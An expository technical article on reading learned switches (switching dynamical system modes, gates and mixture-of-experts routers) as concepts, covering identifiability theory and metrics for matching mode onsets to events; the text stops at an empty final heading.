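# Reading learned routing and switching variables as concepts

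## What a learned switch is and what it means to read one

Many machine-learning models contain switches, also called routing variables. A switch is a discrete value, computed as the model runs, that determines which part of the model runs next, which dynamics apply, or whether a stored state changes. The designer chooses how many settings the switch has and what each one selects. Training on data determines when each setting comes on, and nobody assigns the settings a meaning. Researchers who inspect the trained model often read a switch as a concept, meaning that they notice it flips when something nameable happens and describe the switch by that event.

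Suppose a model has learned to predict the next frame of short videos from a camera above a table. For each frame, it picks one of four modes, each with its own rule for how the scene changes. A researcher plays back some clips with the mode number shown in the corner. The model mostly stays in mode 1 or 2, but when a ball rolls into view, it switches to mode 3. The researcher writes, "Mode 3 means an object has appeared."

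This table-top model is hypothetical, but published readings take the same form. In *Switching Linear Dynamics for Variational Bayes Filtering*, Becker-Ehmck, Peters and van der Smagt (2019) trained a model on three simulated agents moving through a maze and described some of its switches as encoding walls. In *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021) described another model's switches in terms of a billiard ball's collisions and the moment a robot grasps an object.

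### Three families of switch

In a switching dynamical system, the switch selects a rule of motion. The model represents each frame by a hidden state, a vector of numbers xₜ, where t counts the frames. It also holds a mode zₜ, a whole number from 1 to K (K is 4 in the table-top model). At each step the model draws zₜ at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous mode zₜ₋₁, and then moves the hidden state by the rule that belongs to the new mode:

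xₜ = fₖ(xₜ₋₁) + noise, where k = zₜ

A separate function turns xₜ into a picture. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, draw the mode using a K × K table of transition probabilities, where the entry in row i and column j is the probability that mode j follows mode i. If the diagonal entries are close to 1, the model stays in one mode for many frames. The rules fₖ can be neural networks, but Becker-Ehmck and colleagues keep them linear, so each mode has one matrix that multiplies the hidden state and another that multiplies control inputs, such as an agent's acceleration. They also let the mode depend on the hidden state and the controls as well as the previous mode.

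Such a model generates a video from modes. To read modes off a real clip, a researcher works backward from the frames to the modes that best account for them. In the model of Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, the network that infers the mode at frame t can also take later frames as input. Mode 3 could therefore come on shortly before the ball is visible, even though nothing in the model had predicted the ball.

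An update gate has two settings, open and closed, and controls a stored state hₜ, the model's memory of earlier inputs. At each step one part of the network proposes a new value cₜ for the memory, and a gate value gₜ between 0 and 1 settles how much of the proposal gets through:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + gₜ · (cₜ − hₜ₋₁)

With gₜ = 0 the memory stays exactly as it was. The gates in two older recurrent networks, the long short-term memory network and the gated recurrent unit, follow a smooth curve that never quite reaches zero, so every input changes the memory a little and there is no exact moment when a gate opens. Gumbsch and colleagues built a network, GateL0RD, whose gates close fully. Each number in the memory has its own gate, with value max(0, tanh(s)), which is zero whenever s is zero or negative. A small network computes s from the current input and the previous memory. A gated version of the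 table-top model might open one gate when the ball comes in, store the ball's speed, and keep that number unchanged until the ball hits something.

Routers belong mostly to large language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the leading open language models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models, according to Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*. In an ordinary layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has E such networks side by side, the experts, and a router that picks k of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write out the steps. The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by one learned vector per expert, which gives the scores sᵢ = wᵢ · x. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up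 to one, gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Only the k experts with the largest weights run, and the layer outputs their weighted sum:

y = Σ gᵢ · Expertᵢ(x), over the k selected experts

Details vary between models. Those that Hernanz trains score each expert with a separate sigmoid, rescale the selected weights to sum to one, and include a shared expert that runs on every token.

A router makes a new choice for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. It has nothing like a transition table to keep that choice steady, so its choices are usually matched to a kind of text rather than a dated event. The router also chooses a set of experts. With 128 experts and k = 8, there are more than a trillion possible sets, which is a good reason to interpret experts individually, for instance by asking when expert 17 runs.

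These designs have some common origins. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced mixtures of experts with a procedure that divided a vowel-recognition task among several simple networks. Engineers had studied systems with switching parameters since the 1970s. Ghahramani and Hinton connected the two lines of work in *Variational Learning for Switching State-Space Models* (1998, journal version 2000). Their model divides a time series into regimes with roughly linear dynamics, and they show that it can also be derived from the 1991 mixture by making the experts and the gating network (the older name for a router) recurrent.

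### How training shapes a switch

Training usually computes how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A discrete choice provides no useful signal for this procedure, because a tiny change to a parameter either leaves the choice as it was, with no effect on the error, or changes it abruptly.

One remedy is to soften the choice during training. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to the log-probabilities of the modes and passes them through a softmax with an adjustable temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on fewer modes, until nearly all of it falls on one. Becker-Ehmck and colleagues use these weights to blend the matrices of the different modes. They got worse results when they used only the top mode to compute predictions. A "mode" in their model is therefore a mixture that may lean heavily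 towards one rule.

A straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice when the model computes its output but uses a smooth substitute when training computes the weight updates. Gumbsch and colleagues use one to count gate openings, and *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the report on a very large scientific model, describes one for its routers. Hernanz points out that without a straight-through estimator or a separate balancing term, a router learns only through the mixing weights of the experts it selected. Training then gets no signal about how well the other experts would have done.

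Without a corrective, a router can also end up sending most tokens to a handful of experts, as Hernanz describes, because an expert that receives more tokens early on gets more training, which leads the router to favour it further. A load-balancing loss counters this by adding a penalty during training. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, give the penalty as E · Σ ℓᵢPᵢ, where E is the number of experts, ℓᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the share of router probability that falls on it. With eight experts, the penalty is 1 if traffic is perfectly even and 8 if every token goes to the same expert with full probability. The shares ℓᵢ come from discrete choices and have no useful derivative. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that training therefore treats them as fixed weights and adjusts only the probabilities, so the penalty acts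 most strongly on the busiest experts. Many recent models supplement or replace this loss with a bias that, after each training step, lowers the selection score of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises that of every underloaded expert.

Balancing makes an expert harder to interpret, because it evens out the traffic whatever the text is about. A token may reach expert 12 only because the bias has pushed down another expert that would have ranked first. The preference that the bias corrects may also have nothing to do with content. In Hernanz's experiments with small models, one choice of training algorithm gave the inputs of the first router a strong common direction, so the router scored the same experts highly for all tokens. Early in training, the busiest expert received, on average, four to seven times its fair share.

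Gates have a comparable setting. Gumbsch and colleagues penalize each opening, and on the billiard task a larger penalty produced fewer openings. The number of moments a gate seems to mark therefore depends partly on the designer's choices, as does the number of modes in a switching system.

### Three claims in one sentence

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean when they say that an internal state represents something. Some ask only that the state carry information, others that the information be useful and come in a usable format, and others that the system actually use it. "Mode 3 means an object has appeared" is loose in the same way. It can make any of three claims:

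1. Mode 3 coincides with the arrival of objects.
2. Mode 3 carries information about arrivals that a person could use.
3. The model uses mode 3 to handle arrivals.

Mode 3 coincides with arrivals if it comes on in the same frames where objects enter, more often than chance would produce. But a switch can coincide with every arrival and still be a poor sign that an object has arrived. Suppose mode 3 comes on at all twenty arrivals in a set of clips and at eighty other moments. Someone who sees only the mode number and announces an object each time mode 3 comes on will be wrong four times out of five. Conversely, if a mode comes on exactly ten frames after every arrival and at no other time, it never coincides with an arrival, but an observer can infer every arrival from it.

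One of the earliest readings of experts shows this gap. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton trained a mixture on ten vowels spoken by 32 men, 28 women and 15 children. In one version the gating network received only the identity of the speaker, and the experts divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. Their percentages work out to 13 of the 15 children going to a single expert, but eight women went there too, so guessing "child" for a speaker sent to that expert would be right 13 times in 21. "Man" is a more accurate name for the expert that took most of the men, which received 27 men and five women.

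Neither result establishes what the grouping represented, because men, women and children differ in the typical frequencies of their vowels, and a split by frequency range would produce much the same groups. The split also changed with the gating network's input. When Nowlan and Hinton gave the network the vowel frequencies instead of the speaker's identity, the experts divided the data by tongue position, and the four front vowels always went to one expert.

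A claim about use needs causal evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three kinds of question: what is associated with what, what happens when someone changes part of a model, and what would have happened in one particular case. Their running example is a language model that refuses a request. If a researcher can predict refusal from a layer's activity, the layer carries information about refusal, but it may not produce the refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both. The same doubt applies to mode 3. A ball that enters the frame brings new edges, movement near the border and a jump in prediction error, and mode 3 may be responding to any of these.

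Part of the causal question about a switch is already settled, because the mode selects the rule. Replacing mode 3 with mode 2 generally changes the prediction, unless both modes have learned the same rule. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues exclude that case by assumption in their theory. An ordinary hidden state, by contrast, may hold information that nothing downstream depends on.

This guarantees only that the mode has an effect, and the effect is whatever f₃ does. Suppose f₃ blurs the predicted frame, which keeps the average error low whenever something unexpected happens. Forcing mode 3 off would then worsen predictions of the frames after a ball's arrival, even though the mode has nothing to do with objects in particular. For the third claim to hold, f₃ has to do something suited to arrivals, such as adding a moving thing to the hidden state. Mode 3 should also come on rarely, or not at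 all, when somebody merely turns on a lamp. Forcing and removing switches can test this if we examine how the prediction changes, not only whether it does.

Some philosophers also require that a state that stands for something can be wrong about it. Suppose a shadow crosses the table, mode 3 comes on, and the next predicted frames contain a ball that is not there. If mode 3 stands for the arrival of an object, this is a mistake. If "stands for" only means "correlates with", the shadow is just one more thing that mode 3 responds to, and nothing could count as a mistake. Baker and colleagues make the point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The person reaches left for an object on the right, yet their visual states depend on the scene as tightly as anyone else's, so a purely statistical account gives no basis for calling those states wrong.

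Harding (2023) gave three criteria for representation in language models: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three to networks that carry out a simple causal model, and suggests that the parts of the network that play a variable's causal role inherit what the variable represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues instead that the test need not include the possibility of error, because a representation or misrepresentation on its own explains neither success nor failure. On either view, clips in which mode 3 comes on with no object present are among the most useful to examine, because the predictions that follow can't be explained by a ball and so show what the mode contributes.

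### One switch, several concepts

All of this assumes there is one concept to find. A unit that responds to a single concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Many individual neurons in language models are polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Sharing causes little confusion as long as the features that share neurons are rarely active together.

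A simpler reason a switch can be polysemantic is that it has too few modes. On the table, balls arrive, bounce, stop, leave and pass behind one another, and four modes cannot give each of these five events its own mode. Lasy and colleagues make the same argument about experts, since text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts. Whether the things that share a mode or an expert are related is a separate, empirical question.

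A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a hidden state. If it succeeds on new data, the information is present in a form that a simple readout can extract. Some information is present but harder to extract. Baker and colleagues note that signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear readout can recover it only after much further processing. For a single switch, a probe is a short table showing how often an object has just appeared, given each mode. It can be compared with a probe on the full hidden state. If xₜ gives the ball's position precisely and zₜ only weakly indicates that a ball is there, then the model carries information about balls, but mode 3 is a poor place to look for it.

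A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network meant to undo superposition. It rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use, the first half multiplies the hidden state x by a learned matrix and keeps only the few largest results. The second half turns these into a reconstruction x̂, and training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each feature is meant to match one concept, so that a polysemantic expert can be described by a list of the features that bring tokens to it. Joshi and colleagues caution that a good reconstruction does not make the list unique, and that written descriptions of features can score well even when the underlying structure is random. Both problems also affect any account of a switch that relies on such features.

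## When the true modes can be recovered from data

The table-top model's training loss measures how well it predicts the next frame, not whether its modes are the true ones. If another model predicted the same clips equally well but switched modes at different moments, "mode 3 means an object has appeared" would describe one training run and might not hold for the next. Statisticians use the term identifiability for the question of whether unlimited data would determine the modes, and up to what ambiguities.

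### Different modes, same predictions

Mode numbers are arbitrary. If we swap labels 2 and 3 in both the rules and the transition table, every prediction stays the same, so four modes can be numbered in 24 equivalent ways. On simulated data, where the true modes are known, researchers choose the numbering that best matches them before scoring a model. Renumbering doesn't affect how a mode is interpreted, because the interpretation describes the mode's rule, which stays the same.

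A more serious ambiguity is which time steps belong to the same mode. Suppose a number x halves at every step, also changes sign if a fair coin lands heads, and has a little noise added. One model of this series has a "keep the sign" mode (xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁) and a "flip the sign" mode (xₜ = −0.5xₜ₋₁). Another has a "go positive" mode (xₜ = 0.5|xₜ₋₁|) and a "go negative" mode (xₜ = −0.5|xₜ₋₁|). On a plot of the next value against the current one, the first pair of rules makes two crossing lines and the second makes a V on top of an upside-down V, which together form the same X. The two models give every possible series the same probability, so no amount of data can favour either. Yet they assign different modes to roughly half of all steps, however the modes are numbered.

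Models that are not exactly equivalent can also fit the data well with the wrong modes. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics*, simulated cars on an oval track with four true modes, two for the straights and two for the turns. In one version, a car's position nearly determined its mode, and in the other, the transitions were gradual and noisy. All the switching models they trained reproduced the training data almost perfectly in both versions. On a second trial, three standard models identified the true mode 74% to 82% of the time in the first version but only 32% to 34% in the second. Random guessing among the four modes would get 25%.

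### Turns cut into straight pieces

Suppose a particle moves in unit steps. It takes 20 steps east, then turns left by 10° a step for 18 steps, then takes 20 steps west. Most people would count two modes, going straight and turning left.

Now give a model linear modes of the simplest sort, each of which adds a fixed displacement to the particle's position. Seven of them, pointing at 0°, 30°, 60° and so on up to 180°, follow the path with an error of at most 10° in direction, or about 17% of a step's length. Nineteen of them, one for each direction the particle takes, follow it exactly. A nonlinear model can instead keep the heading θ in its hidden state, along with the position (a, b), and use the rule

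θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + u, aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + cos θₜ, bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + sin θₜ

with u = 0 in one mode and u = 10° in the other. Two modes now follow the path exactly. Anyone who inspects the nineteen-mode model will find compass directions, and no mode that means "turning".

Whether a turn is linear depends on what the hidden state holds. If it holds the velocity as a vector, a steady turn multiplies that vector by a rotation matrix. This is a linear rule, so a single linear mode can represent the turn, but only at one rate of turning, because a sharper turn needs a different matrix.

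Dong, Seybold and colleagues (2019) made this comparison on images in *Collapsed amortized variational inference for switching nonlinear dynamical systems*. They drew a moving particle in 28 × 28 pixel frames. The particle had three modes (going straight, turning left and turning right) and stayed in each for about 25 steps at a time. Its speed and rate of turning varied from path to path. They gave a linear and a nonlinear model five modes each. The linear model used several modes for each turn, while the nonlinear one came close to the true three. The two models' reconstructed images looked very similar.

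The researchers compared the learned modes with the true ones using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases detected). Frame by frame, the nonlinear model scored 84.3%. The linear model scored 29.4% when each true mode could be matched to only one learned mode, and 61.5% when the researchers merged its modes to fit the true ones as closely as possible. Splitting true modes into extra pieces therefore explains only part of the linear model's error, because merging would have raised the score to 100% if every piece had lain inside one true mode.

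Both models were poor at identifying the exact frame of a switch. The nonlinear model scored 11.3%, or 82.5% with a tolerance of five frames.

More flexible rules bring the opposite risk. If the hidden state in the example also stored u, one nonlinear rule could cover both straight and turning motion, making the switch almost unnecessary. When Dong and colleagues trained a model with flexible rules, it settled on a single mode. A mode that is used more early in training comes to be used even more, as also happens with a router's experts. To counter this, they penalized uneven use of the modes, gradually removing the penalty during training.

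### What the theorems establish

A family of models is identifiable up to relabelling if any two members that give every series the same probability are the same model with its modes renumbered. In *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families*, Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane (2026) require the two members to match in the number of modes, the probabilities of the first mode and of each later one, the distribution of the first observation, and the rule of each mode.

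Balsells-Rodas and colleagues proved in 2023 that the true modes can be recovered in Markov switching models, where the researcher observes xₜ directly. The proof assumes that each mode gives a Gaussian distribution for the next value and that any two modes differ in mean or covariance for at least some previous values. It also assumes that the means and covariances are analytic functions of the previous value. An analytic function equals a power series near every point, as polynomials, sines and networks with smooth softplus units do. Two analytic functions that agree on any small patch agree everywhere, so two different ones can be equal only on a set of zero volume.

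The function |x| is not analytic because it has a corner at zero. Assuming that the modes are analytic therefore rules out |x| and leaves the crossing lines, "keep" and "flip", as the reading of the X. The data alone do not decide between the two readings. A network with the common ReLU units can compute |x| exactly, so a researcher who used one could end up with either reading.

The proof runs as follows.

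1. With K modes and T steps there are Kᵀ possible sequences of modes. The distribution of the series is a weighted sum of one density per sequence. For the four-mode table-top model and ten frames, that makes 1,048,576 densities.
2. A theorem of Yakowitz and Spragins from 1968 covers such sums. The total determines the densities and their weights exactly when the densities are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless all the weights are. If two models had the same total, subtracting one from the other would give zero, so each density in the first would have to cancel an identical one in the second.
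3. For two steps, suppose that Σ λₐᵦ pₐ(x₁) pᵦ(x₂ | x₁) = 0, where a is the first mode and b the second. Hold x₁ fixed. Because the rules are analytic, for almost every x₁ the densities pᵦ(x₂ | x₁) are different Gaussians, and different Gaussians are linearly independent. So Σₐ λₐᵦ pₐ(x₁) = 0 for each b. The starting densities pₐ are different Gaussians too, so every λₐᵦ is zero.
4. Induction extends the argument to longer series.

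Step 3 is new. Older results for hidden Markov models assume that successive observations are independent once the modes are fixed, but here each value depends directly on the one before. The renumbering must also stay the same over time. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2 cannot be renumbered as 3, 1, 2, 3, because its second and fourth modes are the same, while those of 3, 1, 2, 3 differ.

The theorem holds for any probabilities of the mode sequences. If a fixed transition table sets those probabilities, the data determine the table as well. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to rules that depend on several past steps. Hulsman and colleagues extended it to other kinds of noise, including Gamma and Laplace, and to variables that affect each other within a single time step. They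 still require that the modes do not depend on past observations.

A switching dynamical system adds a layer, because the researcher sees a picture yₜ = D(xₜ) + noise instead of the hidden state xₜ. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues assume that D is piecewise linear, that almost every picture comes from only one hidden state, and that one knows the distribution of the noise in the picture. The data then determine the modes up to relabelling and the hidden state up to an affine map, x′ = Ax + b with A invertible. In the new coordinates, the rule of mode k becomes

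fₖ′(x′) = A fₖ(A⁻¹(x′ − b)) + b

A mode that covers leftward motion in one model covers the same motion in the other. But the statement "the first hidden number is the ball's horizontal position" may be true of one model and false of the other, because A can mix horizontal with vertical. The 2026 extension by Balsells-Rodas and colleagues narrows the ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifting the coordinates. It assumes that the hidden coordinates have independent noise and that, between some two modes, the noise variance changes by a different factor in each coordinate.

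### When the hidden state affects the switch

A fixed transition table gives a ball the same chance of changing direction in the middle of a box as at the wall. Recurrent switching lets the table depend on the previous hidden state, so a change becomes likely only near a wall. In May 2026, Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues proved identifiability for such models in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*. Their proof also allows any smooth invertible picture function in place of the piecewise-linear one.

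In return, they put more conditions on the modes. In some region of the hidden state, each mode must be more likely to continue than to end. Each mode must also have a short history that makes it clearly the most probable, and all these histories must end at the same point. Each mode needs at least one direction in which its noise is no smaller than any other mode's. If other modes tie with it in that direction, its average prediction must not be a blend of theirs. At least one rule must also be locally invertible.

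A ball that always moves along one of four diagonals shows why these conditions help. Four paths can end at the same point in the middle of the box, each arriving from a different corner. After each path, the forecast of the next frame is a weighted sum of the same four single-mode forecasts, with a different one having more than half the weight each time. These four equations can be solved for the single-mode forecasts. Under the condition on the noise, any other model with the same forecasts must then have the same modes, though perhaps in a different order.

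The theorem guarantees recovery of an unknown number of modes, or of the switching probabilities, only when the transition table varies analytically with the hidden state. A ball in a box does not meet this condition because the table jumps at the hard walls. In that case, the theorem applies only if the number of modes is known in advance, and it does not cover the switching probabilities.

We can recover the true modes only if we restrict the model in some way. Replacing each value with its percentile makes any continuous distribution flat, and a flexible enough picture function can undo that replacement. A hidden distribution with two humps can therefore produce the same pictures as one with five. In a mixture without time, we then can't recover even the number of components. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues say there is "no free lunch" here, because the rules can be flexible only if the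 picture function is simple.

Invertibility is a demanding requirement for video because it rules out occlusion. When one ball on the table passes behind another, the frame no longer determines the hidden ball's position. The same is true of a ball that has not yet rolled into view, if the hidden state includes its position.

### Recovery when the true modes are known

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues tested the 2023 theory on simulated series with three modes and a two-dimensional hidden state. With between 2 and 100 observed numbers per step, their model recovered the modes with F1 scores of 0.996 to 0.998. They then treated the hidden state as the position of a ball and rendered it as 32 × 32 colour video, and the score was still 0.988. The model learned the rules much less accurately from video, where their distance from the true rules was 0.309, against 0.031 or less in the other tests.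 They attribute this to the training objective, in which the quality of the reconstructed pictures outweighs the fit of the dynamics. A model can therefore recover the modes well but learn their rules inaccurately, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret a mode by what its rule does.

The 2026 study of recurrent switching used 10,000 videos of a ball bouncing in a box, with one mode for each of the ball's four directions. The table gives F1 scores for the modes on the 64 frames each model was given and on the next 36 frames, which it forecast. The last column measures how different the forecast frames look from the real ones after 500 frames (lower is better).

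| Model | Mode F1, frames seen | Mode F1, frames forecast | Picture error at 500 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent switching, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.027 |
| Same model with a fixed transition table | 0.867 | 0.362 | 0.092 |
| Nonlinear model of Dong and colleagues | 0.998 | 0.913 | 0.059 |
| 2023 model with a fixed transition table | 0.819 | 0.345 | 0.106 |
| Recurrent network without modes | none | none | 0.028 |

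The network without modes forecasts the distant future as well as the best switching model, so accurate prediction does not require modes. The theorem does not explain most of the differences between the models. Dong and colleagues did not design their model around identifiability, but its switches depend on the scene, and it recovers the modes almost perfectly. The two models with fixed tables can usually identify the ball's direction but cannot predict a bounce.

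Recovery also depends on the training method. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues compared several ways of inferring the hidden state for the same kind of model, in a test with four modes and ten hidden coordinates. Three approximate methods recovered the modes with F1 scores of at least 0.990, but their hidden coordinates correlated with the true ones at only about 0.62. A fourth, which inferred the modes with a separate network, recovered the coordinates no better and had an F1 score of only 0.757 for the modes. With the new method, which computes the likelihood exactly, the correlation was 0.977. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues conclude that identifiability alone is not enough for reliable recovery.

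### Choosing the number of modes

When the data determine the number of modes, a model with too few cannot match the true distribution exactly, and a model with too many can do so only by leaving the extra modes unused or duplicating a rule. This suggests training models with one mode, two modes and so on, and stopping when the likelihood of held-out data levels off. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues tried this on simulated data with three or five true modes, and the likelihood levelled off at the right number both times. With one mode too many, the model used the extra mode less than 1% of the time. With seven modes available and three true ones, the model used the extra modes 4.75% of the time and the fit got worse.

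This success depends on the rules having the right form. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that, in mixtures with no time dependence, if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the probability that the model assigns to any particular finite number of components falls to zero as the data grow. This happens because enough data makes every small mismatch detectable, and adding another component can always reduce it. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives the example of recordings from several neurons, where a true number exists but nobody knows the exact shape of each neuron's contribution. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes such mismatch as frequent, "perhaps even invariable, in practice".

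The turning particle is the counterpart in a time series. Straight pieces only approximate a curve, so the more precisely one measures the path, the more a model gains by using nineteen pieces instead of seven. The number of modes found in real data therefore depends as much on the rules the model is permitted to use as on the process.

A model with fewer modes than the data has to merge some of the true ones. Wang and colleagues fitted models to the paths of Formula One cars and used the stretches between numbered corners as reference states, with 16 corners at Shanghai and 18 at Suzuka. A standard recurrent model with linear modes fitted the paths well, but its modes matched the stretches poorly, particularly when it had few modes. The corners are only a convenient reference, though, and a driver may take two of them in a single manoeuvre.

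### From identifiable to interpretable

Identifiability theorems assume that the data came from a model in the family, so a model's identifiability alone does not show that the modes it learns from real data are real or that we may interpret them. For real dance videos, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues had no true modes to compare with. They set the number of modes to 16 and acknowledge that the next movement may depend on more than the hidden state just before it. They regard the difficulty of checking such assumptions on real data as a fundamental limitation.

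Two studies of salsa dancing used data from the same motion-capture collection but found different modes. Dong and colleagues obtained three modes, which they describe as clockwise turns, anticlockwise turns, and movement forward and backward. In the 2023 study by Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, one mode covered both forward and backward movement and the turn itself, a second became active just after a turn, and a third covered other patterns. Both descriptions sound sensible, and neither study had true labels to check them against.

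The theorems also compare complete probability distributions, which assumes unlimited data and the best possible model. Actual training can stop at a poor solution or leave modes unused. Identifiability still makes disagreement informative. If two models from an identifiable family divide the same data differently, at least one has not reached the optimum, there are too few data, or the data did not come from the family. Agreement across training runs is weaker evidence because all the runs share the same assumptions, so if the model allows only straight pieces, every run will miss "turning".

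Even when the data determine the rules and the probabilities exactly, the mode of a particular frame must be inferred from them and may remain uncertain. In the X example, the rules for "keep" and "flip" give nearly the same prediction when x is close to zero, so the next value is almost no evidence of which rule applied.

The theorems do not determine what a mode should be called. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues fitted two modes to monthly records of El Niño and Indian rainfall from 1871 to 2016. One mode covered May to September and the other October to April. With linear rules, El Niño affected rainfall only in the May-to-September mode, which agrees with earlier climate research. With nonlinear rules, the model added links that do not yet have support in climate science. The researchers called the modes summer and winter because they could compare them with a calendar. The first could equally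 be called "the warm months" or "the months when El Niño affects Indian rain", since its rule and probabilities would be the same under any of these names.

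## Measuring whether a switch coincides with an event

To test whether mode 3 coincides with the arrival of objects, a researcher needs a list of the frames in which objects arrive, a list of the frames in which mode 3 comes on, and a rule for pairing them.

### Matching onsets to events

The list of arrivals should come from someone who has not seen the modes. In a simulated scene, the simulator can supply it. With real video, people have to mark the frames, and they need a rule for ambiguous cases. A ball might count as arriving when its shadow crosses the border, when its first few pixels show, or when it comes back from behind another ball. A researcher who decides these cases while looking at the mode number can match almost any onset to an arrival.

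Van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, criticise the common practice in which developers run their detection method on real data and then look for known events near the detections. For their own benchmark of 37 time series, they had five people mark the abrupt changes in each series. The plots had no titles, dates or values, so that nobody could use their knowledge of history.

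The researcher then fixes a tolerance of M frames. An onset of mode 3 is a frame in mode 3 that follows a frame in another mode. An onset can match an arrival at most M frames away, and each onset and each arrival can be matched only once. If mode 3 has three onsets within M frames of a single arrival, one counts as a match and the other two count as false alarms.

Suppose the table-top clips contain 10,000 frames, 50 arrivals and 120 onsets of mode 3, and 40 of the arrivals have a match within five frames either way. Then

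recall = 40/50 = 0.80

precision = 40/120 = 0.33

F1 = 2 · 40/(50 + 120) = 0.47

Plain accuracy would be useless here because arrivals are so rare. A detector that never announces anything is right in 99.5% of frames.

These scores should be compared with chance. Each onset can match an arrival up to five frames before or after it, a window of 11 frames. The 120 windows cover 1,320 frames, or 13.2% of the total, so if the onsets were unrelated to the arrivals, about 6.6 of the 50 arrivals would still fall inside a window (slightly fewer if some windows overlap). That would give an F1 score of 0.08. The actual 40 matches are far more than expected by chance. But 80 of the 120 onsets match no arrival, so when mode 3 switches on, an arrival is less likely than not.

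The next step is to watch those 80 moments. If 60 of them are bounces, "something has suddenly changed on the table" may be a better name for mode 3. The researcher would then have to test that name on new clips, because it came from these ones.

A looser tolerance raises both the score and the chance level. With a tolerance of 50 frames either way, randomly placed onsets would match about 35 of the 50 arrivals. In *TSB-SEG*, a benchmark of 592 time series, Chavelli, Yang and colleagues (2026) follow a common convention and set the tolerance at 1% of the series length. For the table-top recording that would be 100 frames either way, and the 50 windows would add up to more than the whole recording. They also warn that F1 can drop from 1 to 0 when a single detection moves by one time step, so they add a version that gives partial credit for near misses. A simpler precaution is to report F1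 at several tolerances, each with its chance level.

The tolerance can also differ before and after the event. *CHASM* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes as data arrive, sets separate early and late margins and distinguishes late detections from missed ones. Separate margins matter for models like that of Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, where the network that infers the mode can take later frames as input. To claim that mode 3 reacts to arrivals as they happen, a researcher should count only onsets at or after the arrival. A mode that consistently comes on late can fall outside the tolerance every time, so it helps to plot the delays for a few clips and set the margins before scoring the rest.

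### Comparing whole segmentations

Matching onsets doesn't account for how long a mode lasts. For a condition that persists, such as "an object is in view", the researcher can instead compare the labels of all frames, usually with one of two scores that don't depend on how the modes are numbered.

Normalised mutual information measures how much the mode tells us about the condition. If H(E) is the uncertainty about the condition E in bits, and H(E | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the mode Z, then

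NMI = [H(E) − H(E | Z)] / ½[H(E) + H(Z)]

The Rand index considers every pair of frames and gives the share of pairs that both labellings treat alike, either by putting the two frames together or by keeping them apart. The adjusted Rand index corrects this for chance:

ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

The expected value is the average over random labellings with the same group sizes, so an ARI of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means a perfect match.

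Suppose an object is in view in 50 of 100 frames, and mode 3 is on in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the others. The two labellings agree on 80% of frames, but the Rand index is only 0.68. The Rand index expected by chance is 0.50, so the ARI is 0.35. The NMI is 0.28.

A useless model could put every frame in a mode of its own. Each mode would occur only once, so you could tell from the mode whether an object was in view. The NMI for this model is 0.26, almost as high as before, but the ARI is 0. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) use the same extreme case to show that mutual information favours labellings with too many groups. Another correction, adjusted mutual information, subtracts the value expected by chance. In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, Romano, Vinh and colleagues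 (2015) recommend it when some of the true groups are small, and the ARI when they are large and equal in size. A condition that lasts only a few frames, such as a ball crossing the border, is a small group.

Both scores also ignore the order of the frames. *Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation* (Chavelli, Boniol and Thomazo, 2025) gives an example of two segmentations with the same ARI. One has a boundary in slightly the wrong place, and the other has a stray fragment in the middle of a long segment. If mode 3 turns off a few frames after the ball leaves, the description "an object is in view" is still roughly right. Stray fragments of mode 3 while the table is empty suggest that the mode also responds to something else.

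### Why unrelated series coincide

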